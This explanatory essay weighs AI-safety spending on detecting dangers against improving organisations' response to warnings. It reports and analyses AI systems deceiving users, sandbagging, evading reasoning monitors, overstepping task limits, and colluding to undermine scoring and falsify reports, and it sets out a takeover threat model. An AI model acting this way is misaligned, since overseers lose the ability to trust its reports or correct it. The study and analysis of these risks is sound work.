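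When *d* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.3, improving response is the better use of effort unless raising *r* by a point takes more than three times as much effort as raising *d* by a point. When *d* is 0.2 and *r* is still 0.3, improving detection is better unless raising *d* by a point takes more than one and a half times as much effort as raising *r* by a point. Neither Barkett and colleagues nor Kroll and colleagues estimate how much effort these improvements take.

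Diminishing returns strengthen the case for spending on the weaker step. Suppose an extra million dollars spent on either step closes 1% of that step's remaining gap. With *d* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.3, the million would raise *d* by 0.001 or *r* by 0.007. Since P is the product of the two, spending it on response would raise P 21 times as much as spending it on detection. If *d* were 0.2 instead, spending it on detection would raise P about 1.7 times as much as spending it on response.

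Responses to warning signs may not improve smoothly as funding increases, though. Kroll and colleagues warn that a critic appointed to question safety claims may provide only the appearance of scrutiny if they lack independence, relevant information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions. If a critic needs all four, funding only three may achieve nothing. Kroll and colleagues also cite experiments in which assigning someone to play devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent wasn't authentic.

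The same problem affects attempts to improve a company's culture. Kroll and colleagues cite the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often treat culture as something they can install, like an operating system. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior employee to overrule a senior one, but the decision holds only if the organisation is willing to take a short-term loss. Response can still be improved, but *r* could stay flat through years of training courses and then jump when a new law or chief executive arrives, which makes it hard to estimate the average effort needed to raise *r* by a point.

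Better detection may also raise *r* by giving managers clearer evidence. Suppose *d* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.3, and one project would add 0.05 to *r* while another would add 0.05 to *d*. The detection project is better if its evidence also raises *r* by more than about 0.032, so a fairly small effect on managers would reverse the ranking.

### Where people and money go now

In 2025 about 1,100 people worked at organisations focused on AI safety, counting part-time staff as fractions. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. Technical research therefore fell from about three-quarters of the total to just over half. Effort has already shifted somewhat towards other work, though not necessarily towards getting warnings acted on.

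About 225 of the technical staff, a little over a third, worked at groups whose main area was interpretability, model evaluations or chain-of-thought monitoring. This is a crude estimate of the effort going into detection research because it assigns each organisation to a single area. It puts all 40 researchers counted at Anthropic under interpretability, and leaves out detection work at groups with a broader focus.

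Effort on organisational response is even harder to estimate. Only about six people worked at organisations whose main purpose was to support whistleblowers or act as a watchdog over AI companies. Many others worked on governance at government offices, think tanks and developers, and some of them wrote rules on reporting and escalation. The total could be from a handful to several hundred people, depending on how much of that work counts.

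The total is uncertain too. It comes largely from estimates based on organisations' websites and leaves out people who work on safety elsewhere, including many academics. A researcher at one of the listed centres said it had about 18 technical staff rather than the 10 listed. A researcher at another centre thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on the relevant questions.

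Funding for AI safety is growing quickly. *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists the main donors, though its figures are often best guesses and sometimes count the same money twice. Coefficient Giving, the largest, is more than doubling its donations in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, had directed $266 million to reducing AI risk by June 2026, up from $89 million at the end of 2025. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, more than three times what it gave in 2025.

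The bulletin doesn't divide these sums between detection and response, and the funders' own categories don't help much. The OpenAI Foundation lists "AI model safety" as a priority, which could pay for a new deception test or a study of how companies handle the results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, has more specific priorities, including liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, which all concern what people can do about a danger once they know of it. The fund typically gives $30 to $40 million a year across all its priorities. These figures exclude what AI developers spend on their own safety staff and computing time.

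Since total funding is rising, donors can support more work on response without taking money from detection. The practical decision is how to divide the new money. FAR.AI, an independent research organisation, is a small example. It plans to expand its technical team, which works on problems including deception, from 15 to more than 30 researchers, and to start a technical governance division (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*).

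### What developers promise to do

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of how developers plan to respond. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also calculated the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
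|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Many of the governance scores are very low. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture, which covers whether staff treat risk as part of their daily work, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Ten scored at least 50% on stating who decides whether to develop or release a model and on what basis. But no company scored above 50% on committing to halt development if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic, one of the four that scored 50%, has since removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

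This doesn't prove that response is the weak half, because the median score for governance is no lower than the medians for identifying and analysing risks. Nine companies scored zero on committing to look for previously unidentified kinds of risk. Most developers promise little in writing about either finding dangers or acting on them.

The right-hand column shows a larger difference. The governance practices that companies have already written down would together score 75%, while their combined best practices on risk analysis would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may need to adopt existing practices in governance but develop new ones in risk analysis. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and an AI developer could copy these arrangements now. But there may not yet be a mature method for measuring some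 of the risks of advanced AI.

If they are right, responding better to warning signs could be cheap in that it needs no new science, but this doesn't help much with deciding what to fund. A company that knows how to run an internal audit and chooses not to won't change its mind because a foundation pays for another paper on internal audits. Funders would have to change what the company wants or what the law requires, and the cost of doing that is unknown.

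The 75% figure may also be too optimistic. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The ratings also measure only whether a commitment exists, not its quality or whether the company keeps it.

Outside checks could show whether companies keep their promises, but audits of how a whole AI company handles risk are still uncommon. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, promises annual external audits of whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, limited to whether it had followed its own procedures. An auditor working within that limit could confirm that a warning had reached the right person without assessing whether that person made a sensible decision.

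### The numbers that are missing

These figures describe staff, grants and written promises. None of them is an estimate of *d* or *r*, so they can't be used to rank detection against response.

To estimate *r*, a developer would have to count all the serious warnings its staff received over a period, including those they handled well, and record what happened to each. Public incident reports can't replace this count, because a warning that led someone to fix a problem quietly may never appear in them.

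Estimating *d* is harder. A company could plant known problems in its systems and count how many its monitors and staff found. This would give a fair estimate of *d* for similar dangers, but the estimate could be far too high for dangers nobody had thought to plant, or for a system that had learned to recognise planted problems.

Costs are perhaps the easiest thing to start measuring. A funder could pay for a better monitor at one company and an independent safety office at another, then compare how many serious problems each company resolved. The comparison would be weak evidence, though, because the two companies would differ in many other ways.

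Past spending is a poor substitute for these numbers. Kroll and colleagues argue that narrow technical solutions persist partly because they are easier to evaluate with quantitative scores. A team that builds a deception detector can report how often it works, while a team that persuades a board to create a risk committee may wait years for the first warning that tests the committee. Donors who like measurable results would therefore tend to favour detection even if response were a better use of their money.

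### Who could move

Safety funding is easier to redirect than safety researchers. Kroll and colleagues say that "purely technical expertise cannot replace sociotechnical expertise", meaning knowledge of how people, organisations and technology work together. If they are right, simply reassigning interpretability researchers to corporate governance would lose much of the value of shifting effort there.

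In the model, if *d* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.3, raising *r* by one point is worth as much as raising *d* by three. An interpretability researcher should then switch to response only if she would gain at least a third as many points per year there. She might not manage that if she has never run an audit or written a regulation. If *d* were 0.2 instead, she would need to gain at least one and a half times as many points, which is unlikely for a specialist but quite possible for a former bank auditor who had moved into technical work.

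Many detection researchers can develop and publish a method without a developer's permission, although the developer still has to run it. Changing who can stop a training run takes more than skill, because it requires access to the people who hold that power. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks give executives final authority. OpenAI's leadership, for example, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risks that remain after safeguards. An outside researcher with an excellent escalation procedure may have no way to get it adopted.

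Lawmakers, regulators, board members and large investors have more influence over such decisions, as do lawyers who defend employees for raising concerns. Few of them are choosing between this work and interpretability research. A funder who wants to improve the response to warning signs would therefore do better to recruit from these groups, or from banking, aviation and nuclear safety, than to persuade detection researchers to retrain.

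Technical staff at AI developers are an exception. They may understand a warning better than the executives who receive it, and they are hard to replace. Kroll and colleagues note that competition for leading AI experts is fierce, and that some change employers when they think a company isn't serious about safety. Engineers can affect the response to a warning without giving up technical work, by refusing to sign off on a release or by leaving and explaining why.

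## Could AI systems hide well enough to make detection the bottleneck?

Almost every hazard in the accident record was passive; the main exception was Nick Leeson's hidden trades at Barings. A worn O-ring was the same whether or not an inspector was looking at it, but a capable AI system might work out when people were checking it and behave well only then. If it did, people would detect a smaller share of dangers than they do with machinery. The *d* in the two-step model would be lower for AI, and a better response would prevent less harm because there would be fewer warnings to act on.

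Occasional deception is not enough to make detection the bottleneck, since a system that lies clumsily about one task leaves plenty of evidence for a monitor to find. Detection is the bottleneck only if systems that can evade the available methods account for most of the expected harm, and if detection research could find those systems, which some detection researchers doubt.

### From open misbehaviour to hidden aims

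A system misbehaves openly when it does something its users would object to and doesn't try to hide it. OpenAI looked for such cases by simulating how GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, would have handled past requests from OpenAI staff. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, describes a case in which Astra was asked to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, though nothing in the conversation explicitly permitted this. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour.

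Occasional concealment is hiding something to finish a task or get credit for it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, catalogued 44 incidents for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 in which agents acted against their users' clear intentions. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 involved both deception and knowingly going beyond the task. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if the companies had applied it.

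That is encouraging about detection methods, but it doesn't show how widely companies use them. The sample is also uneven. METR took 18 incidents from its own capability tests, choosing the most interesting after a quick review, and 24 from public documents. Companies taking part in its assessment shared the other two anonymously. An AI model graded the severity. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies failed to report or catch.

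Sustained concealment means hiding an aim across many tasks and behaving well in the meantime to protect it. Neither METR's catalogue nor OpenAI's monitoring has produced a confirmed case. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. As of Astra's release, OpenAI's monitor had assigned that level only by mistake or in artificial cases that staff built to test it.

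Open misbehaviour and occasional concealment are therefore well documented, and existing methods catch much of both. The case for detection as the bottleneck depends mainly on sustained concealment, which nobody has observed outside experiments. Experiments can still show whether models are acquiring the abilities it requires.

### Models that recognise tests

Developers and outside assessors have measured evaluation awareness in several recent models, and most of their figures are rising.

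Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and read its written reasoning for two of them. Apollo counted how often the model wrote that it might be in a test, and OpenAI did the same in the simulation of staff requests. Anthropic also uses tools that examine a model's internal computation to look for awareness that the model does not write down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company counts transcripts in which those tools connect the awareness to a specific choice the model made.

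| Measurement | Newer model | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception tests, awareness in writing | GPT-6 Astra, 41.1% | GPT-5.5, 27.7% |
| OpenAI's simulated staff requests, awareness in writing | GPT-6 Astra, 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.8% |
| Anthropic's behavioural audits, awareness tied to a choice | Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% | Claude Mythos 5.1, 35% |

The rows use different tests and definitions, so comparisons are mainly useful within each row. Apollo's figure rose to 50.6% at Astra's highest reasoning setting. Counts of written remarks may also understate evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words.

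Apollo also ran a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo said that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because the model so often recognised tests and the assessors had so little time.

Evidence that models recognise tests does not show how this changes their behaviour. Cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) offers a first hint from an outside experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, a closely related model. The researchers gave the model a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when they added a sentence saying that the task was part of a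 benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

OpenAI found the opposite pattern in a larger comparison. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, such as a refusal of access, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records of real coding work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, yet all six behaved worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

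The researchers attribute this to models acting on what they think a test is for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. The researchers matched test and real cases only approximately, and they studied only six models. Still, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

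A model's awareness that it may be in a test can make even an alarming result hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often wrote that the setting might be simulated, which could mean that it would never attack a real target. But models from other companies had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before exceeding their permitted limits in real incidents, so Astra might make the same mistake. UK AISI was still running experiments to find out which interpretation was right.

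Evaluation awareness already makes tests less reliable, but it can make a model behave either better or worse. A model that behaves worse when it suspects a test is not hiding a dangerous aim from its testers. The Fable 5.2 result fits the concealment argument better, and it would be much stronger evidence if someone replicated it across many tasks.

### What monitors can still read

If tests become unreliable, monitoring real work should matter more, and that requires the model's written reasoning to be informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, said that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor had a harder time telling from the model's reasoning what it was doing. Much of the decline came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omitted the evidence a monitor needed even though no one had asked it to hide anything.

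A model could more easily evade this kind of monitoring if it could do difficult work without writing out its reasoning. UK AISI measured this ability with competition mathematics. It estimated how long a problem could take a human and still be solved by the model 50% of the time with no written steps. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure.

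Such a model would also benefit from controlling what it does write. Testers measure this by giving harmless instructions about the form of the reasoning and checking whether the model follows them while still solving the problem. Astra complied on 93% of UK AISI's samples and GPT-5.6 Sol on 48%. OpenAI compared passages of similar length, from 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and got 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. UK AISI says these capabilities could help a model evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra does so.

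OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide sabotage by instructing it to carry out sabotage inside a copy of company systems and conceal it from monitors. Monitors given only the written reasoning missed a substantial amount. A sensitive monitor built for the test, which was also given the model's actions, missed almost nothing. OpenAI then gave Astra mathematical side tasks that it could not solve without writing out its reasoning, and a monitor with the full record detected the work every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably cannot hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* argues that this conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. If OpenAI is right, the risk of evasion is mostly limited to harmful acts that need little written planning.

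OpenAI's production monitoring performed worse than the special-purpose monitor. The production system gives each finding a priority and pages the security team only for the highest. Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below that priority. Under the five steps, the system could observe a sign but still fail to treat it as serious. Better detection research might improve the scoring, but a rule that sends more findings to a person might also solve the problem.

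The margin could shrink quickly. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that its next major release showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and evaded reasoning monitors better in some tests. Changes in design could have a larger effect. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their working through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. OpenAI is fairly sure that this did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models reasoned in a form no human could read (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

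That would be a decision by company leaders to preserve *d*. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, but its report on Astra gave no figure for the limit. If companies can keep reasoning readable by choosing not to build certain models, part of the detection problem is a problem of response.

### Audits in which somebody knows the answer

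The best way to estimate how often auditors miss a hidden aim is to give them a model whose aim somebody else knows. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scorers used in training, and to keep quiet about it. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, but the fourth could only send it questions, as a customer would.

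This was a good result for detection, but it may have depended on access to the model's internals and training data, which the developer controls. One failed team is not much evidence that access made the difference, but it does support giving outside assessors roughly the access an employee has, as Charnock and colleagues recommend. The auditors also knew that there was probably something to find, and the model had not learned to resist their particular methods.

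Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, such as when a model answers questions about dangerous skills wrongly to seem harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (UK AISI, 2025) describes a harder contest in which one team trained several models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those but could not do so reliably. Retraining the models on a correct example of the task brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

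OpenAI's tests of Astra show how well a released model can hide its abilities on request. The company told Astra to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same drop. OpenAI then checked how often a monitor reading the models' reasoning noticed the sandbagging on questions they had previously answered correctly but now got wrong. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a set of software tasks, it caught none of Astra's.

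The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which had access to the whole record, caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the dangerous-knowledge questions. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Seeing the model's actions did not help here as it had with sabotage, because a deliberate wrong answer looks just like a mistake, while a disabled monitor is suspicious whatever the model writes about it.

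This is the clearest current weakness in detection, and it directly affects response. Many pre-set triggers depend on capability tests, so if a model fails a test on purpose, the trigger never applies and even a perfectly disciplined company will carry on in good faith. But Astra sandbagged because OpenAI told it to. When OpenAI asked it to underperform and mentioned that a monitor was reading, but didn't tell it to evade the monitor, the monitor caught about as many cases on the dangerous-knowledge questions as it did without the mention. The tests establish an ability but give little evidence of how often Astra would use it unprompted.

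### Whether interpretability could close the gap

If a model can control its words, researchers can instead examine its internal computation, which should be harder to fake. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave up his earlier view that this approach was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards.

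Nanda argues that people hold behavioural tests and interpretability to different standards. They rightly say that a clever system could fake its behaviour, but overlook equally deep problems with reading its internals. Networks store many concepts in overlapping form, and the tools for separating them introduce errors of their own. Researchers may find a mechanism that produces deception, but showing that a model has none is harder still, because they could have missed it. Nanda therefore wants a portfolio of imperfect methods that fail in different ways, including interpretability, reading the model's written reasoning, and situations designed to tempt a model into revealing its intentions.

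One person replied to Nanda that researchers would not need to understand everything in a model. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. Another answered that, as far as he knew, no existing explanation accounts for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it tries to explain. Nanda agreed that the idea might help in principle but doubted that anyone could do it.

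A more hopeful reply was that companies train models heavily to sound friendly, so their internals may be more reliable evidence than their words. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that its tools can detect a model's awareness of being tested even when the model does not write it down. Nanda's own work has since moved in the same direction. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes his team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to narrower methods that it could check on current ones, and cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness as an example.

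His pessimism is mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks earlier systems, which could already be very dangerous, will be much easier to evaluate and control. He also accepts that large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people have not.

This weakens the concealment argument as a guide to dividing a budget. Even if good hiding makes *d* the more valuable thing to improve, the money may do more elsewhere if the best available methods can raise *d* only slightly. Another commenter on Nanda's article works on control methods that assume monitors cannot read the model's reasoning at all. Such methods often limit what a system can do, so that a failure of detection does less harm. Someone convinced that AI will hide well has at least as much reason to fund these methods as to fund better detectors.

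### Would clumsy attempts come first?

Hiding is a skill, so AI systems will probably be bad at hiding their aims at first. If so, people should catch some early attempts, which would warn them before they face a system that can hide well.

Much of what is known about current models supports this. All the agents in METR's catalogue left evidence that a routine monitor could have detected. In OpenAI's sandbox tests, Astra evaded the reasoning monitor less often when it reasoned for longer, apparently because it had more chances to reveal its secret task. Models also often state what they are doing. UK AISI checked a subset of runs in which Astra was especially likely to overstep the limits of its task, and in every one Astra had considered those limits in writing.

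There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. First, the period of clumsy attempts could be short. GPT-5.5 almost never managed to control its reasoning at the lengths OpenAI compared, but Astra, two releases later, did so most of the time. Second, a system that can estimate its chance of getting caught might behave well until it expects to succeed, and so never make a clumsy attempt.

Early failures also help only if someone acts on them. A company that catches a crude attempt at concealment, patches that one behaviour and ships the model has wasted the warning. If AI systems do hide things clumsily before they hide them well, that is as much a reason to improve how organisations respond to warnings as it is to worry less about detection.

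In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra argued that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a major warning shot and might be the last. She was one of the attack's outside investigators but was speaking for herself. One reason she gave was the pace of change. Six months earlier, a typical published case involved a single agent that edited its own tests or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another cooperated on long projects to undermine the scoring of their tasks. She judged this to be more than halfway from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company.

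She also expected that within about six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep an unauthorised copy of themselves running on a developer's computers. If another jump in cooperation and ambition led them to try, they could weaken the developer's monitoring and draw later, more capable models into the group. Because companies keep handing more of their work to AI, control could eventually pass to the agents.

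Cotra's third reason is that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and were not trying very hard to hide from people. Investigators happened to read the same records. About 7% of the transcripts contained an agent's false account of a command it had run. The false accounts that investigators found were small and fairly obvious trials, but Cotra noted that more extensive falsification might have been harder to notice. Agents that set out to mislead human investigators could hide their actions much better. Finally, she worried that AI companies might paper over the next incident.

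The "more than halfway" figure is a personal judgement on an undefined scale. METR's catalogue also gives some reason to doubt the timing. METR judged that making an unauthorised deployment withstand a serious effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities agents had shown, although most of the catalogue's cases predate the attack by months. Her point about stealth is stronger because it comes from what the investigators saw. The attack was easy to reconstruct partly because its perpetrators were aiming at something other than stealth.

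Better detection methods would not address her last reason, which concerns companies. If she is right overall, the timing of the effort matters as well as how it is divided. A final visible warning would be worth acting on immediately, through containment, monitoring coverage and disclosure rules, while research on detection would help with the later systems that show no such warning.

### What training may leave behind

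Developers who catch a model misbehaving usually train it to stop. But they can train away only the misbehavior they see, which weakens the hope that early failures will lead to safer systems.

Suppose a model has 100 harmful tendencies and monitors can see 80 of them. Training removes 90% of the visible ones and none of the hidden ones, leaving 8 visible and 20 hidden. The model is much safer, with 28 harmful tendencies instead of 100, but the hidden share has risen from 20% to 71%. Someone who looks only at the visible tendencies will think the problem has shrunk by 90%, when it has shrunk by 72%.

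If training taught the model to hide, rather than drop, a quarter of the 72 tendencies that seemed to disappear, the model would end up with 8 visible tendencies and 38 hidden ones. It would still be safer overall than when it started, but it would have nearly twice as many tendencies that monitoring can't find, and those may be worse.

The best public evidence that something like this happens is again about Fable 5.2. When peralice and colleagues ran it on their own benchmark, it cheated in only about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. In most environments it hardly cheated. They first took the remaining cases for errors by their grading software, because the model's account of its work was so convincing. When they looked again, they found that the model had described its solutions falsely, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. They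 tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and is much better only at avoiding recognisable traps. One would expect this pattern if training had removed the visible failures, but nobody compared versions of the model with and without the relevant training, so the results don't show that training was the cause.

The evidence on Astra is mixed. Astra improved on tests that OpenAI built after training, so the training can't have targeted them directly. In one test, the model met a barrier such as a denied access request. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. This suggests that Astra learned something more general than how to pass particular tests.

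The simulation of staff requests is harder to interpret. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra was less than about 47% of its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, there was no real improvement. A gap that large seems unlikely for acts such as deleting data, which are visible in a model's actions, but a smaller gap could still account for some of the apparent improvement.

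OpenAI does not know why Astra became so good at controlling its reasoning. The ability grew during reinforcement learning, when a model is rewarded for successful work, and this had not happened with earlier models. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on what the reasoning said. If that is right, training can produce a model that reveals fewer of its thoughts even when the developer avoids penalizing it for revealing them.

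### Why finding nothing does not settle the matter

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. A clean record is reassuring only to the extent that the methods were likely to find a problem if there was one.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a harmful aim. An audit that never raises false alarms then finds nothing.

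| Chance that the audit would find a hidden aim | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

An audit can remove nearly all of the worry or almost none of it, depending on how strong it is. But nobody knows which value in the left-hand column applies to a system that hides on its own initiative.

More audits help if their blind spots differ. If five independent audits each had a 50% chance of detecting a hidden aim and all found nothing, the probability of a hidden aim would fall to about 0.35%. If all five relied on the same kind of evidence and missed the same things, the probability would stay at 5.3% after the first. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about an earlier Anthropic model, because the AI systems that helped evaluate it came largely from the same family and might share its assumptions.

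By the same arithmetic, a clean audit should always lower the estimated probability of concealment somewhat, if the audit had any chance of finding it. People who see proof of deception both when audits find something and when they find nothing are not using evidence. The absence of known cases of sustained concealment is a reason to think that it is rare in current models, but a weaker one than it was two years ago, because newer models are better at the things that would keep it hidden.

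Experiments in which researchers plant hidden aims in models can narrow the uncertainty, especially if the researchers keep up with what models can do and the auditors don't know whether there is anything to find. But these experiments measure only how well a detection method works when someone uses it. If a company never ran its monitor on a model's work, the lack of alerts would not be evidence that the model had behaved well.

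## Where opponents were hiding, did detection or response fail?

An AI system that hid its aims would be more like a spy than a faulty O-ring. Armies, terrorists, dishonest employees and companies that cheat on tests also try to conceal what they are doing. If concealment alone made detection the limiting factor, we would expect the people who faced such opponents to have had little warning. That was true of some, but many others had been warned.

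### The argument over Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for over a year, and the government knew war was close. Scholars still disagree about whether the government lacked a warning or failed to use one.

Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), found that evidence of the coming attack was scattered across several government agencies. Some of it got lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some of it, and secrecy rules kept some from people who needed it. On this account, Americans had observed a good deal of evidence but failed to recognize its significance and escalate it.

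Wohlstetter doubted that it would be enough for agencies to get better at putting the pieces together. "We cannot count on strategic warning," she wrote, in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *First Lady of Intelligence*. Since the signals before an attack will almost always be ambiguous, she wanted governments to plan in advance how to respond to ambiguous signals, including some that might turn out to be false.

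Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major failures of warning come mainly from leaders' psychology, and less from analysts who fail to detect the relevant data. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He developed the argument in *Surprise Attack* (1982). According to Emilio Meneses's review of that book, the victims in its cases always knew that an attack was possible. France in 1940 was unsure how Germany would attack, the Soviet Union in 1941 was unsure when, and the United States that year was unsure where Japan would strike. The attackers could rarely hide all the evidence.

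Leaders can also have understandable reasons for dismissing a warning. Israel's commanders thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May, so he had less credibility when he challenged the intelligence officers. In October he was right but could not persuade his colleagues. Betts also repeats a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. "I was only wrong twice," he supposedly said. His forecasts would have been right about 96% of the time while failing to warn of either war.

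### Was there a good warning to dismiss?

In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), Ariel Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. He argued that before Pearl Harbor the Americans had no reliable, specific evidence of an attack on Hawaii, so their leaders had no good warning to ignore. Before Midway they had such evidence and acted on it.

The warning before Midway came from codebreakers in Hawaii. According to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), they could read only a small portion of the messages they intercepted, but by the spring of 1942 this was enough to show Japan was planning something significant in the central Pacific. The Japanese called their target "AF", which the analysts believed was Midway. To check, the Americans had the base broadcast in plain English that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards the codebreakers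 read a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. Pacific Fleet commander Admiral Chester Nimitz sent his carriers to wait near Midway, and they sank four Japanese carriers.

Research on old intercepts supports Levite's view of Pearl Harbor. Parker, writing in the *United States Cryptologic History* series, studied Japanese naval messages that nobody translated until 1945. The messages clearly signalled that Japan was creating a massive carrier strike force, but commanders couldn't have dismissed them because nobody had read them.

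The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* describes how codebreakers worked harder to break the main Japanese naval code after the attack. Some of this work was like detection research, because breaking a code makes new evidence readable. Some was closer to coverage, because it meant spending more hours on messages the navy was already collecting. The extra effort helped win a battle within six months.

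Betts answered Levite in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989), but his earlier work had already raised a strong objection, that Pearl Harbor may be unusual. In 1973 the Israelis had warning indicators and disregarded them because they contradicted an existing assessment that war was unlikely. Midway is also an odd comparison because it took place during a war, when nobody had to persuade Nimitz that Japan might attack. A leader deciding whether a war is about to begin has a much harder choice, since mobilising is expensive and could provoke the enemy.

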